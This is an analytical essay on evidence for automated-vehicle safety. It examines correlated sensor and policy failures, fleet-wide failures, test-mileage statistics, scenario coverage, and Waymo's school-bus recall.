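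The miss rates are far too high for a safety case, partly because of how Cao and colleagues count misses. They count an object as missed if the detector places it too inaccurately or finds it only a moment later. The labels also include objects that are barely visible and may not matter to the car. The study does not include radar or separate the results by weather or light. It therefore supports the claim that camera and lidar miss some of the same objects, but the amount of overlap could be quite different in a production car.

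The result can also be applied to rare failures in more than one way. Under 10 metres, joint misses were 1.8 times as common as independence predicts. If the same ratio held for BMW's three channels, the vote would fail about 9 × 10⁻⁷ of the time, less than twice the target. But the same counts give a correlation of about 0.16. If that correlation held, any two channels would fail together at least 130 times as often as the target allows the whole vote to fail.

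Common sense alone can't determine whether the correlation or the ratio would carry over to better detectors. If better detectors eliminate joint misses as quickly as single ones, the correlation might stay at 0.16. If most of the remaining misses come from random noise in each sensor, the ratio may be the better guide. Developers would need joint failure counts from much more reliable detectors, and those counts take a long time to collect.

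### Building dependence into the calculation

Engineers can include known common causes in their risk model. BMW does this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects and each effect has a probability that depends on its causes. In the simulation of the blocked lane, a high speed tends to shorten the detection distances of all three sensors. Werling and colleagues advise keeping even a weak influence in the model if it affects several channels, because its effect on the vote may be large even when its effect on each sensor is small.

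Engineers can use a copula when they know that two quantities vary together but not why. They convert each measurement into its rank among all the measurements of that quantity, then model how the ranks vary together. In the fleet data for cars stopped between lanes, vehicles that were further to the side of the car ahead also tended to jut further into the lane, with a correlation of 0.24 after the conversion. Werling and colleagues use a Gaussian copula, which describes typical cases well but treats the most extreme values as almost independent. If two sensors behave independently on ordinary days but both fail in the worst weather, a Gaussian copula will underestimate how often they fail together.

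Both methods cover only the dependence that engineers have identified or measured. For one of BMW's sensors, the known influences explain about 48% of the variation in detection distance (on a logarithmic scale). The simulation treats the rest as independent noise. Some of it probably is noise, but some may come from unrecorded factors, such as dirt on the stopped car or low sun behind it. If these factors affect several sensors, the simulation underestimates how often two channels both detect the car late.

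At a 2024 seminar, engineers and researchers warned against claiming diversity without proof that the components are sufficiently dissimilar. They also concluded that more research is needed on how to find common causes of failure in redundant systems that use machine learning. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues summarize the seminar in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*.

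### One decision policy behind all the sensors

Three perfect sensors don't help if the car makes the wrong decision. In BMW's example, all three channels use the same safe-distance rule, which assumes that the car can brake at 7 m/s². On an icy road, that assumption is wrong, so all three channels trigger too late.

In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Popov, Strigini and colleagues compare perception failures with failures of the decision policy. In their model, a car moves at random between eight states, defined by its location (at an intersection or between intersections), its speed (fast or slow), and whether a hazard requires it to brake. They took the rates of these changes from recordings of human driving and calculated the chance of an accident within 9,100 hours, a little over a year of non-stop driving.

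The chance of a serious accident was 0.1% when the policy was perfect and perception missed 1 hazard in 1,000, and 1.2% when perception was perfect and the policy had a failure rate of 10⁻⁵. Popov and colleagues describe the difference as two orders of magnitude, although by their own figures it is a factor of about 12 for serious accidents and 17 for minor ones. They conclude that safety is very sensitive to the reliability of the policy, which they define to include any safety monitor.

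The policy figure of 10⁻⁵ can't be compared directly with the perception figure of 1 in 1,000, because they have different units. The perception figure is a probability per hazard. The policy figure has to be a rate per hour spent in hazardous situations, because no other reading fits the results. At one hazard a minute, the car would meet 546,000 hazards in 9,100 hours. If the policy caused an accident in 1 of every 100,000 hazards, it would cause about five accidents in that time, but the model gives a total accident probability of about 3%.

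The model also counts every policy failure as an accident. When perception misses a hazard, however, this part of the study assumes that the car detects it within a few seconds and that no accident can happen before then. At one hazard a minute, the car would miss about 546 hazards in 9,100 hours, with a total chance of about 0.2% that they cause an accident. The study does show that better sensors cannot reduce the risk that remains after the car has correctly detected a hazard. It does not show that developers should worry more about the policy than about perception, because real misses at high speed could be much more dangerous than the model assumes.

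### Planners, checkers and fallbacks

Developers can protect against bad decisions by adding a checker that rejects dangerous plans and a fallback that takes over when a plan is rejected. BMW's production car has a similar design. A main planner combines data from all the sensors and handles ordinary driving. Separate safety checks each use a single sensor, and if at least two detect that the car is breaking a safety limit, the car switches to a safe fallback path.

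A checker is simpler than a planner, so it has fewer ways to make the same mistake, but the two can still share an assumption. If the planner ignores the chance of a child running out from between queued cars, and the checker considers only people already detected, the checker will approve the planner's speed. A fallback can also share hardware, such as a power supply, with the computer it is supposed to replace.

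Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 hazards and the checker misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous paths. If their failures are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in 10 million hazards. But if the checker misses 10% of the dangerous paths this planner proposes, one gets through every 100,000 hazards. Engineers therefore need to test the checker on the planner's real mistakes as well as on invented ones.

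Testing for dependence is practical here. If the checker rejects all 300 mistakes in a representative sample of the planner's mistakes, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of them. Finding 300 mistakes takes a lot of driving or simulation, but far less than waiting for the planner and checker to fail together. The test is valid only if the engineers did not use the same mistakes to develop the checker, and they need a new sample when the planner changes substantially.

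A car with a checker also needs a rule for when the checker and the planner disagree. Participants in the 2024 seminar considered such rules an open challenge. Always obeying the checker is simple, but if it wrongly rejects safe paths, the car may brake or stop where that is dangerous.

### When the whole fleet fails together

Cars that run the same software share its flaws, so their failures are not independent. Suppose a flaw causes an average of one accident a year. The accidents might happen separately over many years, or there might be a 1% chance each year of 100 accidents on one morning. BMW's injury rate would be the same in both cases. But engineers could learn from the first separate accident and correct the software, while the 100 accidents might all happen before anyone could react. Hospitals and emergency services would also find that many accidents at once much harder to handle.

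San Francisco's power cut of 20 December 2025 showed how one event can affect many cars at once. Traffic lights went dark, Waymo cars stopped at intersections and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. So many cars sent requests at the same time that some had to wait for an answer.

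A remote assistance service with enough workers for a normal day can have far too few in an emergency. Suppose 500 cars each need help once every 10 hours and each request takes two minutes. Two workers are enough if the requests are evenly spread. If a power cut makes each car ask for help every 50 minutes, the service needs 20 workers. Stopping may be the safest choice for each car, but many stopped cars can block an ambulance, and a safety case for a single car would leave out that harm.

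Manufacturers can limit such failures by releasing new software to a few cars first and by watching for clusters of problems. Werling and colleagues describe a team that works around the clock, reviews every emergency stop in the customer fleet, and can switch the system off on particular roads. These measures help if problems build up over hours or days. For a sudden event, the safety case also needs a limit on how many cars may stop at the same time and a plan for moving them without remote help.

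### Evidence that would settle the question

Developers could start by publishing a table of how often each combination of channels missed the same obstacle. It would be much more informative than three separate counts and could be compiled from the same tests. They should also publish the conditions of each miss, so that others can see whether fog, darkness or a certain type of vehicle accounts for most misses.

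Even with good tables, engineers cannot quickly show that the shared fraction is as low as 0.12%. To be 95% confident, they need about 2,450 misses by one channel, none of them shared by all three channels. At the permitted failure rate, collecting that many misses takes about six million representative encounters. Staged tests in bad weather produce misses faster, but they measure the shared fraction only for those conditions.

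Customer cars could supply more data by running the software in the background while a person drives. If 100,000 cars each spent 400 hours a year in traffic jams, they would meet about 800,000 blocked lanes a year and reach two million in two and a half years. When all three channels miss an obstacle, none of them records it, but engineers could look for these cases by searching for swerves by the driver that don't match any obstacle the channels detected.

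Until such data exist, a developer could assume that 10% of failures are shared and test each channel accordingly, or lower the car's speed. BMW's speed cap reduces the harm whether the sensors fail separately or together, because a car that does not brake hits an obstacle at 30 km/h with a quarter of the energy it would have at 60 km/h.

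## Whether the data cover the dangerous situations

A count of joint sensor failures, like every other figure in a safety case, is useful only if the encounters it is based on resemble those in which people will get hurt. Developers test a car on some roads, in some weather and with one version of the software, then claim that it will be safe on other days, often on other streets and with newer software. Coverage is the extent to which the tests and data include the situations in which harm will occur.

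### How far a car must drive without a death

A developer could try to drive so far in ordinary traffic that the dangerous situations turn up by themselves. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far that would be. If deaths occur at random at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is:

chance of no deaths = e^(−r × n)

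Suppose a car drives n miles without a death. If a death rate of r per mile would give only a 5% chance of that result, testers can be 95% confident that the car's true rate is no higher than r. This happens when r × n is about 3. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so to show that its rate is no higher, the car must drive 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes this distance from RAND's work. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence, because the fleets of the time would have needed tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive that far.

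Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, just short of the required 275 million. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives a pace of about 50 million more miles per quarter. At that pace, the total would have passed 275 million in July and reached roughly 340 million by early November. The required mileage rises as human drivers become safer. At about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US rate for 2024, it is 250 million miles.

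However, these distances assume that nobody dies. Each fatal crash raises the requirement, whoever caused it:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than 1.09 | Highest plausible rate after 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 1.10 per 100 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 1.75 |
| 2 | 578 million | 2.32 |
| 3 | 711 million | 2.86 |

Waymo's three crashes with a serious injury or death may include fatal ones, so its published totals do not show which row applies.

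Even a car with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of passing the test by driving 275 million miles without a death. Most such cars would therefore fail, and their makers would have to test them for more miles.

Lorenzo Strigini, who worked on the comparison of perception and policy failures, thinks RAND's conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free mileage. Jones (2025) quotes him in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* as saying that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo changes both by updating its software and opening in new cities.

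### A hundred decisions in a hundred million miles

Evidence about unavoidable collisions accumulates far more slowly. If a car had to choose between harmful options once per million miles, it would make 100 such decisions in 100 million miles. If none were bad, engineers could be 95% confident only that the car decides badly less than about 3% of the time. To show with the same confidence that it does so less than once in 1,000 decisions, they would need about 3 billion miles without a bad decision, which would take Waymo's fleet 15 years at its 2026 pace.

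A limit of 3% allows up to 3 bad decisions per 100 million miles. If one in five of these kills someone who would otherwise have lived, they add 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than half the death rate for human drivers from all causes.

The 100 decisions also differ from one another. If they fall into ten equally common types, such as a pedestrian ahead with a cyclist alongside, the car has faced each type ten times. Ten good decisions show only that the failure probability for that type is below about 26%.

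Engineers can't judge a decision only by who got hurt, because people may die after a good choice or escape unhurt after a bad one. Suppose a bad choice raises the chance of a serious injury from 10% to 20%, and the car chooses badly one time in ten. In 100 collisions there would be 11 serious injuries on average, compared with 10 if the car always chose well, and that difference is too small to distinguish from chance. To judge a decision, engineers have to simulate what the other options would have led to, so their judgment depends on the simulator as well as on the car.

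### Collecting scenarios from many places

Waiting for dangerous situations to arise in ordinary driving takes too long, so developers collect them and test them deliberately. No single company or country encounters all of them. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes a European effort to connect separate scenario databases, so that a developer can search them all from one place for scenarios that match the roads and conditions in which a car will drive.

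Pooling data from different sources lets a developer test the car's reactions in more situations, but the developer should not use the pooled data to estimate how often each one occurs. An accident database may record a child running out from behind a bus, but not the thousands of buses from which no child ran. Estimating frequencies requires recording ordinary driving continuously and extracting every scenario of a given type.

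The European projects are still developing measures of coverage. A simple measure divides each feature of a scenario into ranges and counts the combinations that the tests include. With five features and ten ranges each, there are 100,000 combinations, so 1,000 different tests cover at most 1% of them. Most of the rest may be harmless or impossible, so the percentage is hard to interpret.

Another measure, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the number of situation types recorded exactly once to estimate the chance that the next situation will be of a new type. If 10,000 recorded conflicts include 50 such types, the chance that the next conflict will be of a new type is about 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. This measure is more useful because it estimates what the data are missing. But it assumes that future driving resembles past driving, and the result depends on how narrowly engineers define the types.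 For example, if they count "a pedestrian crosses" as one type, they will seldom find a new one.

### Why 100 test runs missed an influence

A test track lets engineers stage a rare situation as often as they need. Werling and colleagues use track tests partly because customers' cars carry an older generation of sensors. Data from those cars can show how often vehicles stop between lanes, but not how well the new sensors will detect them. The engineers record the raw sensor signals during each test, so they can run new software on the recordings without repeating the test.

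They first have to decide what to vary. In an example with the partly blocked lane, sensor specialists list four conditions that might affect how early a sensor detects the stopped vehicle:

| Condition | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways offset of the stopped vehicle | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Angle of the stopped vehicle | 0° | 30° |
| Speed of the automated car | 8 m/s | 17 m/s |
| Rain | 0 mm/h | 3 mm/h |

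The team begins by changing one condition at a time. It tests the combination with all four values low, then four more combinations, each with one value high. It does 20 runs of each combination, 100 in total. The results show that offset and speed matter, but give no sign that the angle or the rain does.

The team then tests all 16 combinations six times each, for 96 runs in total. This time it finds that the angle matters too, and that its effect depends on speed. The estimates are also about a third more precise, even though there are slightly fewer runs.

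The data are simulated, so the true answer is known. Werling and colleagues drew them from this formula, in which each x is −1 for a low value and +1 for a high one:

result = 3 + offset − 2 × angle + 3 × speed − 2 × angle × speed + noise

At low speed, the two terms that contain the angle cancel out, so turning the stopped vehicle from 0° to 30° changes nothing on average. At high speed, the same turn changes the result by 8 units. The first experiment varied the angle only at low speed, so even a million runs would not have revealed the effect. This error is worrying for a collision decision because the angle looked harmless but has an effect only when the car is driving fast.

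Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ten conditions with two values each have 1,024 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. Engineers therefore test a selection, assuming that a few conditions and pairs of conditions account for nearly all of the effect. This assumption often holds for a sensor's typical performance, but it is riskier for crashes, some of which may happen only when low sun, a wet road and an oddly loaded trailer coincide. The experiment also leaves out any condition that none of the specialists lists.

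### Estimating crashes from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so developers also try to learn from them. One way is counterfactual simulation, which Waymo uses to predict its crash rate. The simulation's accuracy is limited by how realistically its simulated road users behave.

Extreme-value methods estimate how often crashes happen from how often near misses happen, without simulating each event. Suppose cars come within half a second of a collision 1,000 times in 10 million miles, and the count falls to a third with each tenth of a second closer. Five steps bring the margin to zero, so the estimate is 1,000 ÷ 3⁵, or about 4 collisions. If the count fell by a factor of 2.5 at each step instead of 3, the estimate would be about 10. A small error in this factor can therefore change the estimate greatly, and engineers have the fewest observations close to the collision,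 where they need them most.

The method also assumes that crashes are the extreme cases of the same process that produces near misses. This is plausible when a car detects another vehicle cutting in and brakes a little too late. The assumption fails if the car never detects a pedestrian, because it then drives on without slowing down. Its earlier near misses all involved people it had detected, so they contain no information about that crash.

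### Giving credit for evidence from before the drive

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao, Strigini and colleagues have applied to self-driving cars, lets developers use what they know about a car before it drives its first mile, without describing that knowledge in more detail than they can justify. BMW's estimate of a failure probability starts by treating every value as equally likely. In conservative Bayesian inference, the engineers instead make only a limited statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate". The method then considers every belief consistent with that statement and uses the one least favourable to the car.

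In the least favourable case, the car's rate is either exactly a tenth of the human rate or just above the human rate. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is good enough are:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × e^((p − ε) × n)

Here p is the human rate and ε is a tenth of it. Engineers who start with 90% confidence have odds of 9 to 1, and they need odds of 19 to 1 to reach 95%.

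| Confidence beforehand | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 10% | 524 million |

Good earlier evidence can reduce the required driving by about 200 million miles compared with RAND's figure. If confidence starts at only 50%, the car has to drive further than RAND's calculation requires. If somebody dies, the method also requires a minimum possible fatality rate above zero, since a car with a rate of zero could not have caused a death.

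The saving depends on the 90%, which has to come from the design, the tests and the record of earlier versions. If those tests left out the dangerous situations, both the 90% and the result are too high. The method usefully makes this assumption explicit, but it cannot show that the assumption is right.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the known ways to reduce test driving. For each method, they checked whether the saving could be calculated, what might make it invalid, which steps were missing, and whether testers could use the method without access to the system's internals. Every method had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. This negative result deserves some weight because Continental, a supplier that would benefit from shorter tests, funded the research.

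A draft technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, suggests that a Level 3 system needs about as much test driving as a current Level 2 system. The usual calculation for Level 3 gives a distance too long for anyone to drive. The draft figure is therefore closer to a practical compromise than to a derived requirement, and the other evidence has to compensate for the shortfall in test driving.

### Many dangers that are each very rare

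Philip Koopman's heavy-tail argument is that a car can pass all these tests and still regularly meet new dangers, because many types of situation may each be very rare but common when taken together.

Suppose two cars each have 1,000 dangerous events in 100 million miles. The first car's events come from ten types of situation, each occurring about 100 times, so engineers find all ten and eliminate them by correcting the software. The second car's events come from 10,000 types that each occur once in a billion miles on average, so engineers see only about 950 of them in 100 million miles. Even if they correct all of those perfectly, the car's rate of dangerous events falls by less than 10%. Correcting the new types found in another 100 million miles would remove less than a tenth of the remaining events.

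The two cars start with the same record but differ in how often the same problem recurs. A developer therefore needs to publish the number of problem types that occurred only once, as well as the total number of events.

Rare dangers also add up in BMW's calculation. The engineers accept the falling tree because it contributes only 0.4% of the human rate of severe injuries, but 250 such dangers would together reach that rate. Summing the accepted risks accounts only for the dangers on the list. BMW's best protection against dangers nobody has thought of was probably to limit the product to slow motorway traffic in good weather.

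### New cities and new kinds of road

Waymo operates in 15 American cities, but its published comparison with human drivers covers five metropolitan areas, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that it hardly ever snows in those areas. Waymo plans to open in Toronto in 2028, according to El Español. Data from Phoenix and Los Angeles are weak evidence of how well the cars would brake on packed snow or detect a pedestrian behind a snowbank.

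An average over several cities can also hide poor results in one of them. Clubic describes a study of 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers overall, but 4% more in Austin. The Austin figure comes from far fewer miles, so chance may explain it. Still, a regulator in a new city should not assume that the 68% will apply there from the first day.

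NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that on higher-speed roads, Waymo's cars could slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. In a separate recall that year, NHTSA warned that the cars might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. A person could list these situations in advance, yet hundreds of millions of miles on city streets were not enough to prepare the cars for them.

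### Injuries predicted from earlier crashes

A safety case also uses past data to convert a crash into a probability of injury. Werling and colleagues take two published models, one for people in the car that hits and one for people in the car that it hits, and combine them. Both models use only the sudden change in speed that each vehicle undergoes:

change in own speed = impact speed × other vehicle's mass ÷ combined mass

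A 1.5-tonne car that hits a stationary car of the same mass at 40 km/h changes speed by 20 km/h. If it hits a stationary 15-tonne truck at the same speed, it changes speed by 36 km/h, so its occupants face a much greater risk.

Researchers fitted these injury models to crashes in which a person was driving. Someone using a Level 3 system may be turned sideways or holding a laptop, and the airbag may protect them less well. Robotaxi passengers often sit in the back, where the belts and airbags differ. If the true chance of a severe injury is 15% where the model predicts 10%, the injury rate for that scenario is 50% higher than estimated, and thousands more sensor tests would not reveal the error.

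Models of pedestrian injuries have a similar problem. An error in the model can change the choice between braking and swerving only if it affects one option more than the other. For example, if the model was fitted mostly to frontal impacts and underestimates how badly a swerving car injures a cyclist from the side, the car will swerve too often.

### A software update and stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past.

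According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had long had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and needing to move. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with this release, so the many miles driven with earlier versions gave no evidence of it.

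Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September and identified the first known case on 22 September through its own monitoring. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo decided on a correction on 30 October and had installed it in every car by 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles, although they already had the new software.

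The Austin school district reported five more violations in November, after the update, while Waymo believed that its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that the district had documented 23 violations by late January, and that it again asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school.

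At least one later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus. Human drivers are evidently a low standard here, but the case also shows that correcting the prediction software could not have fixed the whole problem.

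On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations came after Waymo declared the remedy complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Data on encounters with school buses are plentiful. Waymo's safety chief said in January that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If the figure was 3,000 in autumn 2025, the 12 citations in seven weeks amount to about one in 1,750 encounters. Waymo could have shown an improvement on that rate with about 5,250 encounters without a failure, or less than two weeks of driving. Counting the failures was harder, because citations depend on someone noticing. Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing cars,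 but in most dangerous situations the other vehicle has no camera.

The problem did not appear in Waymo's crash statistics because nobody was hit. A fleet can therefore keep an excellent injury record despite a serious weakness until a child steps out in front of one of its cars.

### How much monitoring and phased release can limit

Developers can reply that they do not need to foresee everything. If they release software in stages, find problems quickly and meet fewer new ones over time, few people are exposed to each mistake.

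The school-bus case partly supports them, because Waymo noticed the problem and nobody was hurt. But Waymo did not notice it between the release in August and the broad deployment in mid-September. A short trial on a few cars can miss a rare defect. At the fleet's 2026 mileage, 5% of the cars trying a new version for a week would drive about 190,000 miles. They would have an 85% chance of encountering a defect that occurs once in 100,000 miles, but only a 2% chance of encountering one that occurs once in 10 million.

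The company then discovers the rarer defect when it occurs in the full fleet. Eight weeks passed between the first known school-bus case and the end of the update. At the 2026 pace, Waymo's cars drive about 31 million miles in that time. A defect that seriously injures someone once in 10 million miles would injure about three people before the correction reached every car, compared with 20 in a year without monitoring. In a fleet ten times the size, the same defect would injure about 30 people in eight weeks. Companies that expand therefore have to find and correct defects faster to keep the harm from each one constant.

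Each new software version also restarts part of the mile count. If a version stays in use for six weeks, the fleet drives about 23 million miles with it. Even if no one dies, those miles alone show only that the version's death rate is below 13 per 100 million miles, a limit 12 times the human rate. A developer can argue that most of the software has not changed and that the old miles still count for those parts. The school-bus defect makes that argument harder to accept without proof, because a change in one part of the software altered how an older feature behaved.

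Regulators are not yet equipped to check the argument. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that David Harkey, president of the IIHS, considers current data collection inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. The European project CERTAIN is working on methods for monitoring automated cars throughout their service, including after software updates, but it runs until 2028.

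A falling rate of new scenarios would be stronger evidence if developers committed to a list of scenarios in advance. Before opening in a city or installing a major update, a company could give its list to an independent assessor, who would count how many of the next 100 serious conflicts were missing from it. If none were, the assessor could be 95% confident that the list leaves out fewer than about 3% of such conflicts in that city and with that software. In Waymo's review before its San Francisco launch, 25% of the simulated collisions had no matching scenario. If a new city produced a similar share, the company would have good reason to keep its fleet there small until the share fell.
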